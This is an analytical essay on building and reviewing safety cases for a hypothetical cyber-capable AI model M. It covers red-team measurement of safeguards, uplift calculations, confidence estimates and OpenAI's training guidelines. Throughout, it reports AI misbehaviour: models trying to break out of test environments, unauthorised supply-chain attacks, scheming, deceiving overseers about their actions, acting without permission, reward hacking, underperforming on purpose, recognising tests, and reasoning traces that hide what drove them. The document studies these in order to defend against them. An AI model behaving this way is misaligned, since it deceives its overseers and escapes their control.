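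Nobody can test the top claim directly, so the developer divides it into subclaims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. The developer also gives an argument for why the subclaims are sufficient. Goemans and colleagues mainly use two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example by treating each kind of attacker separately, and works only if the list of parts is complete. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to test, for example by using hired testers in place of criminals, and works only if the substitute is representative. Goemans and colleagues attach these conditions to the argument as side-claims. An evaluator should probably read the side-claims first, because a developer with excellent evidence about its testers can still be wrong about criminals if the testers aren't representative.

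The developer also lists defeaters, which are reasons a claim in the case might be wrong. For example, if a claim relies on testers having failed at a task, one defeater is that they were paid by the hour and so had little incentive to succeed. The developer can respond by repeating the test with a bonus for success, or it can leave the defeater in the case as an admitted weakness.

Some risk will remain. Safety engineers expect a named person, the risk owner, to decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it, and to record the decision. The developer also lists the conditions that reopen the case. For M these would include a new version of the model, a new tool for it to use, a published way around its safeguards, a serious incident and the end of the six months. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that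 when a company builds on somebody else's model, the supplier may change the model without telling the company.

### Two notations for one argument

Large safety cases are hard to follow as plain text, so engineers usually draw them as diagrams. One small part of M's case is the claim that a customer banned for criminal requests does not regain access for at least a week.

In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), the claim could be, for example, that banned customers can't regain access within a week. The argument is a substitution, in which hired testers stand in for banned customers and their failure to regain access implies that banned customers would fail too. A side-claim is that the testers are at least as resourceful as banned customers. The evidence is a report showing that none of twenty testers regained access within a week.

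Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six kinds of box instead of three. The claim becomes a goal. The decision to rely on hired testers is a strategy, and the reason for it is a justification. "M's public service, with identity checks" is context. The belief that the testers tried as hard as criminals would is an assumption. The test report is a solution, GSN's name for a reference to evidence. One kind of arrow shows what supports a goal, and another shows the context in which it applies.

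The choice between GSN and CAE matters less than it may seem, because a reader can't determine from either notation whether twenty testers are enough. GSN makes context and assumptions harder to overlook, which helps when a case depends heavily on its setting. In a 2014 count, three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in GSN. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because it is easier for newcomers to read.

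### Four families of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds, including inability and control arguments. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. A control argument is that the restrictions around the system prevent it from causing one.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that M could cause a catastrophe but claims that it reliably behaves as intended. The developer has to show good behaviour in a wide range of tests and then explain why it will continue after release. Conditions may change after release, for instance because the public spends far more effort looking for weaknesses than the testers did. Some inputs that make M misbehave badly may also be too rare to appear in the tests but common enough to come up when millions of customers use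 it.

Clymer and colleagues suggested two ways of dealing with this. The developer could argue that M would cause a catastrophe only if it were deliberately waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, and then show that it isn't doing so. Or it could argue that M internally represents whether an action is safe, and find a way to read that information. They thought both would probably require fundamental research advances.

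In a deference argument, the developer relies on another AI system's judgement that M is safe. The developer must show that this adviser judges at least as well as human experts and that it gives its honest judgement. Showing that it is honest requires a trustworthiness argument about the adviser, so the developer still has to establish that an AI system can be trusted. Deference could still help if the adviser were easier to check than M.

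Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move from inability arguments towards deference arguments as AI systems became more powerful. They also rated sixteen specific arguments on how practical they were, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would work for very powerful systems. No argument received full marks on all three.

### The inability case of 2024

When Goemans and colleagues published their safety case template in November 2024, developers relied mostly on inability, the argument that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. They often did so without stating the argument explicitly. The template sets out the steps of that argument for cyberattacks.

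The safety case begins with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer describes several risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person without technical training who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a hard one.

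Testers can't attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks, usually exercises in which the model must find a hidden string of characters in a test system. The pass mark is based on human performance. If novices using the model do no better than novices using a search engine, and worse than a cybersecurity apprentice, the model has not raised them to the apprentice's level. The developer must also show that its testers drew out the model's best performance, by giving it suitable tools and training it further on the tasks, because a low score could come from poor testing or from a model that deliberately did badly.

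The template lists defeaters, which are reasons its argument might fail. A developer under commercial pressure may choose test tasks that its model is bad at. A hostile government may have better training data than the testers. Novel attacks are a bigger difficulty because testers can't write a test for an attack no one has thought of. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release and on procedures for revising the case and taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim, with no argument to connect them. The objection is sound because even good monitoring doesn't prevent a novel attack and at best helps the developer discover it sooner.

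### Why inability no longer works for the leading models

Less than two years later, a developer could hardly make this case for a leading model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating. A model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

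In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and used them to run commands on the computer running the browser. It also scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better on that test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for Sol.

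The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has similar results for other models. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The same version of Mythos was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

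These networks are small, and the model starts with access to them. AISI notes that they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A developer could therefore still argue that its model can't break into a well-defended bank. But that argument doesn't work for Astra, whose rating concerns well-protected targets. Inability arguments still work for small or specialised models, such as one that only translates novels. They may not work for open models much longer, since AISI found in July 2026 that two leading open models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

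M has not completed a simulated attack, but this is weak support for keeping the inability argument. Suppose M failed all ten of its attempts. At the 95% confidence level, its success rate could still be as high as 26% per attempt, which would give an attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten more tries. The failures may also reflect how the testers ran M. AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its networks and expected more tokens to improve the results further. The version of Mythos that completed both simulations was newer than the one AISI had previously reported on, so a small update could also enable M to complete an attack. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

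A careful developer would therefore assume that M can carry out such an attack, and base its case on something else.

### Measuring the safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts from the assumption that an imaginary developer's AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. The developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, filters its inputs and outputs, checks customers' identities, bans those who keep making suspicious requests, and pays people who report weaknesses. In the safety case, the developer has to show that these measures keep the added risk below a threshold.

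The test measures how much effort it takes to get harmful help from the assistant despite its safeguards. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need. A red team, hired to get past the safeguards, then tries to obtain useful answers. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). For each tester, it records how many requests had succeeded after a given amount of time.

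The developer tests account bans separately, because banning its own testers would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. Instead, it tells testers when they would have been banned and adds time to their results. To set the added time, a second team measures how long a banned person needs to regain access, and experts adjust that figure to account for illegal methods that the testers may not use.

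The testers' incentives matter as much as the measurements. The developer hires people with a record of this kind of work, pays them large sums for success, and gives them no company shares. It also must not train the safeguards specifically on the testers' requests, because the safeguards would then be better at stopping the testers than at stopping anyone else.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of resistance to misuse, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a clear improvement, but a refusal rate doesn't measure how long a determined person would need to get past the safeguards. For GPT-5.5, The Decoder reports that AISI got past every cyber safeguard after six hours and could not verify how well OpenAI's final configuration held up.

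### From effort to expected damage

To turn effort into risk, the 2025 example uses what it calls an uplift model. It concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Let *a* be the number of serious attempts they make each year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of how much time they are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. The expected damage per year is:

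*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the uplift, the damage that the assistant adds. (The paper's printed formula for the first world uses the unprotected assistant's success curve, apparently by mistake.)

The safeguards enter through time. Without them, a novice who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days for *r* requests. With them, the same requests take an extra *E*(*r*) days, which the red team has measured, so:

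*p*(protected, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unprotected, *r*/*Q*)

A novice gets equally far in the end but takes longer, and many will give up first.

Suppose novices make 20 serious attempts a year and each success causes $100 million in damage. The red team finds that the safeguards make each day's worth of requests to M take three days of effort, so a novice who spends 90 days gets only as far as they would have in 30 days without safeguards. All values in the table are invented.

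| Time a novice will spend | Share of novices | Chance of success without M | With unprotected M | With protected M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70% | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 90 days | 25% | 0.1% | 4% | 1% |
| 360 days | 5% | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| Weighted average | | 0.075% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Expected damage per year | | $1.5 million | $44 million | $10 million |

Unprotected M would add $42.5 million in damage a year, and protected M adds $8.5 million. Half of protected M's damage comes from the 5% of novices who will persist for nearly a year. If they made up 10% of novices, with fewer giving up after 30 days, protected M would add $12.5 million. If their share stayed at 5% but there were 40 attempts a year instead of 20, it would add $17 million. Surveys of experts can't estimate these numbers very precisely.

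The calculation also depends on how the effort is spread. If the safeguards impose only a single six-hour delay, they add 2.5% to 30 eight-hour working days, and the damage would be close to that from M without safeguards. The time to the testers' first success would therefore be misleading by itself, so the developer needs their whole record of progress.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They admit that some are false but say that all can be made conservative. Three matter most for M. The first is that the number of attempts is fixed, but a public hacking agent might encourage people who would never have tried. The second is that time is the only thing M changes, but M might also make a successful attack more damaging. The third is that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, but they might choose an easier plan.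 A developer can allow for these possibilities by raising its estimates, but if it raises them too far, no useful model will pass.

In the example case, the red team keeps working after release. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is soon enough, the paper simulates a complete and sudden failure of the safeguards. With its example values, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, because novices still need time to finish their projects.

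That result probably doesn't carry over to M. An agent that can work through a simulated company network may finish an attack in hours or days, so a month's delay would be far too long. The paper leaves open how to handle such fast-moving harms. Its safety case also relies on the claim that the assistant poses no serious risk except by helping novices, and on expert judgement that it can't cause large-scale harm by itself. Neither is safe to assume for M, which could help professional criminals and has the skills to attack systems on its own.

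### A claim tree for Model M

M's case therefore needs more branches than the example. The table gives each claim, the evidence for it and the most worrying defeater. A claim numbered 2.1 supports claim 2, and claims 1 to 6 support the top claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: public access to M for six months, with the listed safeguards, adds at most $15 million a year to expected damage from cyberattacks | Claims 1 to 6 | Several safeguards fail together |
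| 1. Serious harm would come from novices, skilled criminals, M acting without authority, or theft of M | List of hazards; outside review | Somebody invents a new kind of attack |
| 2. Novices add at most $8.5 million | Claims 2.1 to 2.4; the uplift calculation | M attracts people who would not have tried |
| 2.1. The test requests represent what novices would need | Review by security experts | Novices find a route that the experts missed |
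| 2.2. The testers are at least as able and motivated as novices | Hiring records; bonuses for success | Thousands of customers find what a few testers missed |
| 2.3. The safeguards in use are at least as strong as those tested | Records of both configurations | An update weakens a filter |
| 2.4. The estimates of attempts, patience and damage are on the high side | Survey of experts | The experts have no past cases to learn from |
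| 3. Skilled criminals add at most $4 million | Comparison with the tools they already have; identity checks | M saves experts more time than expected |
| 4. M acting without authority adds at most $1 million | Tests that tempt M to leave its task; monitoring | M behaves differently outside the tests |
| 5. Theft of M's weights adds at most $1 million | Security audit | An employee copies them |
| 6. The developer can detect and stop misuse fast enough to keep these estimates valid | Response drills; authority to switch M off | An attack finishes before anyone reacts |

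The estimates add up to $14.5 million, just below the limit. This total is valid only if claim 1 is true, because a missed route to harm would add to the damage but not to the total. If twice as many novices were willing to persist for a year, the total would rise to $18.5 million and the top claim would fail.

M's failed break-ins don't appear in the table. The developer could add them to claim 4 as extra reassurance, but the safety case would still hold if M succeeded next month. The refusals M received matter only as a sign of how much effort a break-in takes, which the red team measured.

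Claim 3 is the weakest. The uplift model was built for novices, and a professional criminal has more money, more patience and better alternatives. If the developer can't support this claim, it can narrow the scope. OpenAI did this with Astra by initially limiting its most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. M's developer could give the public a version that only repairs code and reserve the full agent for security firms it has vetted.

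The evidence for claim 4 can depend heavily on the choice of test. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would try to break into the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Later that month AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach a target through software that it trusts. The two results are compatible because the model faced different temptations in each set of tests. But a developer that had run only the first set would have seen a perfect result and been too confident in claim 4.

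The evidence for claim 6 must include response times, measured in minutes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own training and testing. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is much faster than a month, but a quick agent could still do a lot of damage in an hour. For public use, OpenAI says that its monitors automatically stop potentially unauthorised activity, which will sometimes interrupt honest customers. A regulator would also want to know how many of M's attacks such monitors would miss.

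### The objection from safety engineering

Nearly all the evidence in M's claim tree dates from after training. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think this is the main fault of AI safety cases in general. Developers build a model, test it, and then explain why they should be allowed to release it. In established practice, engineers begin the case when they begin the design and keep revising it until the system goes out of service.

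The York researchers compare this with aircraft. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights confirm only part of that. A manufacturer with no record of those decisions could not get an aircraft approved by flying it a few times and reporting no crashes. The York researchers add that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power. If AI researchers leave out the methods those industries rely on, the comparison gives them little support.

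Their alternative starts with the hazard. Engineers first try to eliminate it, then reduce the risk that remains, and finally decide whether to accept what is left. One example is a model that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The ability comes partly from the training data, which is too large for a developer to remove every relevant document. The developer can use human ratings to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this is imperfect, the developer can also train the model to reason about safety rules before answering. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and any side effects, such as the model flattering its users.

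They also sketch a larger case in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events appear below it: CBRN capabilities, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but has different aims. For each event, the case has to show what the developer did during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research rather than a particular model, so the sketch shows what kind of evidence a developer would need at each stage but does not show that any model is safe.

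The York case study also shows how hard it is to state the residual risk. As an example of risk reduction, it cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10% in tests to under 1%. The case study suggests that a developer might accept the remaining risk. But 1% of a million tasks a day is 10,000 tasks, and a risk owner would also need to know how much harm each would cause before accepting that risk.

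Defenders of AI safety cases have several answers. Lee and colleagues explain that engineers specify what an aircraft should do before they build it, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. M's developer could not have predicted from its training plan how many software flaws M would find. Testing the finished system will therefore always matter more for AI than for aircraft, however careful the developer was earlier.

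The criticism also applies to some of the work more than the rest. The York authors acknowledge that *Safety cases for frontier AI* briefly discusses the earlier and later stages of a system's life. Goemans and colleagues wrote only about deployment but said that earlier decisions also mattered. The 2025 safeguards case continues for as long as the model is in use but omits the design stage.

Eliminating the hazard is harder for M than for a chatbot. Hardly any chatbot users need help with nerve gas, so a developer can remove that material from the training data and lose little. AISI found in October 2026 that such filtering worked well for open biological models, although further training might undo it. M's customers pay for the same ability that attackers want, which is finding software flaws, so removing it would make M safe but leave it without buyers.

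Still, the York paper is right that a developer makes important safety decisions before the final tests, and recent practice is moving towards this view. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, put stronger barriers between its training systems and the internet, and began to require more evidence of good behaviour during training. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Astra's abilities made these precautions necessary weeks before any customer could use it.

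M's developer could add a seventh claim to its tree, that it managed the risk at each stage of M's development. The evidence would include records of what the developer left out of the training data and why, when it first noticed M's hacking skill, whether it strengthened M's isolation then, and which safer designs it rejected. The developer can't honestly reconstruct most of this after M is finished, so it would have to start keeping records before training begins.

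## How a safety case is assessed

After M's developer writes its safety case, someone must decide whether to believe it. The developer's estimates total $14.5 million a year in extra damage, and the limit is $15 million, so one modest error could mean that the true total exceeds the limit.

### The review, step by step

A reviewer starts with the scope and the risk criteria. M's case covers six months of public access through the developer's own servers. If the sales team has promised customers a copy that runs on their own machines, the case describes a different product, and the reviewer can send it back without reading further. The reviewer also has to ask who set the $15 million limit and whether anyone changed it after seeing the test results.

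The reviewer next tests each inference. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) apply Assurance 2.0, a method described by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. Every purely logical step must be valid, and every step from evidence to a claim must reach a level of credibility fixed beforehand. In one example, a developer claims that it could take a model offline within seven days of detecting a new kind of attack, and supports this with claims about three activities that staff carry out in turn. All three claims can be true and the conclusion still false, because staff might lose days between activities. The case therefore needs a side-claim that there will be no such delay, and the reviewer then knows to check it.

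Some inferences are faulty because a word changes meaning from one claim to another. For example, M's developer might use "attack" to mean any attempt to break in in one claim, but only a successful attempt in another.

The reviewer then searches for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types, illustrated here with the claim that M's testers were at least as able as novices. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a teenager getting past M's filters in an afternoon when no tester could. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as errors in the hiring records. An undercutting defeater is a reason that the evidence, even if accurate, does not support the claim. For example, the testers may have excellent records in stealing passwords, which has little to do with tricking a language model.

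Reviewers cannot pursue every doubt, so Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how much they would reduce confidence in the top claim, whether they would break the argument's logic, how likely they are to be correct, and how much work they would take to resolve. They also want people from outside the company to take part, with the explicit goal of finding flaws.

The reviewer then reproduces the most important evidence. For M this is the red team's work, which determines the $8.5 million estimate for novices. Regrading a random sample of M's answers takes little work, but the reviewer has to choose the sample. If the developer's graders got 5% of the answers wrong, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one mistake. If they got 1% wrong, the chance is only 39%, and the reviewer would need about 300 answers to raise it to 95%.

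Hiring a second red team costs more, and its value depends on how different it is from the first. Let *C* be the claim that M's safeguards are strong, *E*₁ the first team's failure to get past them, and *E*₂ the second team's failure. Barrett and colleagues give this relation, which follows from the rules of probability:

P(*C* | *E*₁ and *E*₂) / P(*C* | *E*₁) = P(*E*₂ | *C* and *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁)

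The left side is the factor by which the second failure raises the reviewer's confidence. Say the reviewer is 80% confident that the safeguards are strong after the first team's failure, and any team would fail against strong safeguards 98% of the time. Against weak safeguards, a team that uses the same tricks as the first would fail 90% of the time, but a team with new tricks would fail only 30% of the time. The reviewer's confidence then rises to 81% if the team with the old tricks fails, and to 93% if the team with new tricks fails.

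Some doubts will remain after all this, and the reviewer has to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby's test, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, is whether "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". M's case does not pass yet, because it is quite credible that twice as many novices as the developer expects would persist for a year, and that alone would take the total above the limit.

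The reviewer can now recommend acceptance, refusal or acceptance with conditions. A condition should address a particular weak claim. For example, if the claim about skilled criminals is weak, the regulator could restrict M to security firms it has vetted. A refusal should name the claim that failed, because under a rebuttable presumption the developer may try again, and the developer needs to know whether to hire better testers or build better filters.

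Acceptance of a safety case is valid only while the facts it relies on remain true. If someone publishes a way around M's filters, the developer will probably learn of it before the regulator does, so the law should require the developer to report it immediately. The law should also specify whether M stays on sale while the reviewer reassesses the safety case. It might suspend M automatically after the most serious changes, such as a theft of its weights, and set a short deadline for reviewing the others.

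### Putting a number on confidence

A reviewer who accepts a safety case may be wrong. Barrett and colleagues compare the reviewer to a weather forecaster who has been right 19 times out of 20, and whose prediction of a sunny day therefore deserves 95% confidence.

Imagine a simpler case for M with only three claims, all of which must be true. The reviewer is 95% confident that the testers were good enough, 95% confident that the safeguards in use match the ones they tested, and 90% confident in the estimate for skilled criminals. If the three claims are independent, the reviewer's confidence in all of them together is

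0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.81

The reviewer can avoid assuming independence by adding up the doubts instead:

1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.80

The chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the claims' separate chances of being false, so the joint confidence is at least 0.80. It is also at most 0.90, because a case that needs every claim to be true can't be more certain than its least certain claim.

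Independence matters much more when a developer offers several arguments for the same claim, any one of which would be enough. Two arguments that each have a 10% chance of being wrong have only a 1% chance of both being wrong if their errors are independent. If both rely on the same test logs, that chance could be as high as 10%.

Barrett and colleagues tried both calculations on a small, seven-component part of a cybersecurity case. To reach 95% confidence in the whole, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, which they thought would be very hard to achieve. M's claim tree has nine claims that rest directly on evidence. At 95% confidence in each, the joint confidence would be 63% if the claims were independent and could be as low as 55% if they were not. In the earlier comparison, releasing M did more good than harm only if the regulator was over 99% confident that it was safe enough.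 To reach that level, the reviewer would need about 99.9% confidence in every claim, which is more than a survey of experts about how patient criminals are can justify.

The 63% is the reviewer's confidence that the whole written argument is sound. The remaining 37% is not the chance that M is too dangerous, which may be lower, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. If M's testers were less able than novices, one claim in the case is false, but M's filters may still be good enough.

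Many safety engineers distrust such numbers altogether. Barrett and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway studied the proposed methods for quantifying confidence and found that they can give implausible results. Supporters of the methods had usually illustrated them with examples, without testing them in controlled experiments or against past cases. Simple averaging would also give implausible results. If confidence is 99.5% in each of nine claims and 50% in a tenth, the average is about 95%, even though a case that needs all ten has at most a 50% chance of being right.

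Bloomfield and Rushby expect their own method to avoid this criticism because its calculations are conservative and they apply it only to arguments that have already passed the logical checks. Yet they advise against taking the final figure at face value and would use it only for comparisons. Practitioners seem even more doubtful. Of 19 interviewed, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

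Comparisons are still useful to a reviewer with limited time. In the three-claim example, raising the weakest claim from 90% to 95% brings the total to 86%. Raising one of the others from 95% to 99% brings it to only 85%, and probably takes more work.

Each figure in a safety case also needs a source. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models as the experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel makes separate estimates and then revises them. Anyone can rerun the procedure, which is an advantage over a meeting of human experts. But estimates from ten copies of one model aren't independent, and rerunning a biased procedure will reproduce the bias.

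Engineers in older industries can use standards to decide how much assurance is enough. ISO 26262, which covers electronic systems in cars, requires more rigorous work for greater risks. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer decides for itself.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

Unlike an aircraft part, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result, which makes test results less reliable as evidence. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured models' ability to recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Shown one transcript from a test and one from ordinary use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. That model is now more than a year old, and newer ones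 may do better.

When a model recognises a test, the reviewer has an undercutting defeater, because the model's good behaviour there may reveal little about its behaviour in use. Recognition doesn't prove that the model will behave differently in use. If M stayed on its task in all 1,000 tests but remarked in 600 of them that this looked like a test, the reviewer might count only the other 400. By the 3/*n* rule, the highest rate of misbehaviour consistent with the results would then rise from 0.3% to 0.75%. M may also have recognised some of those 400 tests without saying so.

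A test may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. The reviewer should ask for results at several levels of effort, since one score can't show whether the model has reached its limit. If M completes 8 steps of a simulated attack with a million tokens, 12 with ten million and 16 with a hundred million, there is no reason to think 16 is its limit. If it completes 15, 16 and 16, that limit is more plausible. The developer can't assume that the cost of tokens will stop attackers, because criminals who use stolen accounts don't pay for them.

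Reviewers have made up for some of these problems by reading a model's reasoning trace, the text in which it works through a problem before it acts. A model that plans to cheat sometimes writes the plan in its trace. But the trace may leave out what influenced the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers planted hints in questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average.

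This evidence seems to be getting worse in newer models. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in early September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which says that the monitorability of frontier models is "degrading" and quotes Pachocki's description of it as "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". One of the three had been looking for the cause of the drop while at OpenAI. The company and its critics disagree about much else, so their agreement on this point is fairly strong evidence, though it doesn't show how large the drop was.

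An absence of alerts is weaker evidence of safety when monitoring is poor. Suppose a model completes 10,000 tasks without an alert. If its monitor would catch 95% of misbehaviour, the upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour is about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. If the model's trace has become so uninformative that the monitor would catch only half, the bound rises to 0.06%, and if the monitor would catch only 5%, it rises to 0.6%. Tests with planted misbehaviour can give an estimate of how much the monitor catches, but real misbehaviour may be harder to detect.

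OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive about its actions than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by thezvi. This shows that OpenAI's tests can produce results bad enough to stop a release, but they may still have missed worse behaviour in the models that passed.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

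OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines are one of the more detailed attempts to turn all this into a procedure. They cover reinforcement learning runs but not internal or public use of the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A regulator could not use them to clear M for release, but it could borrow much of the review process.

The technical part of the case has to cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Alignment means training a model to act reliably in the ways people intend. The main danger in training is reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by a trick, such as tampering with the test, and so learns to use tricks. Under the guidelines, developers should check training data by hand and with AI agents, repair tasks that reward cheating, and adjust the graders to penalise it. They should also track how often the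 model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which this recognition blocks further progress.

Under the guidelines, automated graders should not see the model's reasoning. If a grader marked a model down for writing that it planned to cheat, the model might learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and still cheat. The reviewer would then lose one of the few ways to detect the cheating.

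Containment means keeping the model inside its sandbox, the isolated environment where it trains. Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model, and test every service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of the internet. They should keep records of agents' actions that nobody can edit afterwards. These records would be more useful to M's reviewer than a summary, because neither M nor an employee could have altered them to hide something embarrassing.

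The monitoring system should catch as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically. This makes stopping the default, much as a presumption of danger does.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, describes the approval procedure. After the training team has finished its case, another person writes a dissent report that sets out any flaws in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team must answer the report. The Chinese wording leaves unclear whether its writer comes from another team or the same one. Someone from the same team would not be much of a safeguard, because they would have the same deadline.

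The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run. If each would independently stop 70% of dangerous runs, only about 3% would get past all three. But they read the same document and work for the same company, so their mistakes will probably overlap, and the true figure could be closer to 30%. Vetoes also increase false rejections. If each leader independently stops one safe run in ten, the three together stop 27%. The blogger thezvi would nevertheless like the board and some technical staff to have vetoes too, so that one level of management does not hold all the power.

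The leaders responsible for a training run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* confirms. This gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but perhaps also to find fewer incidents. The guidelines partly offset that second incentive by opening the case to internal oversight bodies and giving auditors enough access to check its claims.

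The company should have a plan to pause every affected run immediately if a new problem, such as a sandbox vulnerability, might invalidate the case. It should also be able to trace what a misaligned model has influenced, such as training data it generated or another model it graded. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by changing or repeating parts of the training. The company then publishes the findings and tells affected outsiders as soon as possible.

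According to thezvi, an incident should count as soon as a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a barrier stops it, and the guidelines don't clearly say so. He has a point, because if a model tries a locked door a hundred times, the claim that it stays on its task is false even though the lock held. He thinks the list is good but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

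OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", but some of the plan is now in place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company has introduced safety cases. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. Frontier training takes place without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out. The company now monitors every internal use of a frontier model that involves tools. Lehane adds that OpenAI had already begun monitoring Astra's full activity, including its reasoning, and requiring it to pass an alignment test before wider use by employees.

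OpenAI still judges its own safety case. The November post says that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, under the oversight of a board committee. This wording doesn't commit the company to a review. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI can decide against its own product, but not what it would do if the doubts were subtler or a competitor were about to overtake it.

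### Who does the reviewing

An outside reviewer needs independence, competence and access to the evidence. California's legislature has passed AB 1405, which would require AI auditors to register and would set rules on their independence, transparency and accountability. Lehane endorsed the bill on 9 September 2026, when it was on its way to the governor. Registration alone can't make an auditor competent. A firm that has spent years checking hiring software for bias could be independent but not know how to test whether M can escape a sandbox.

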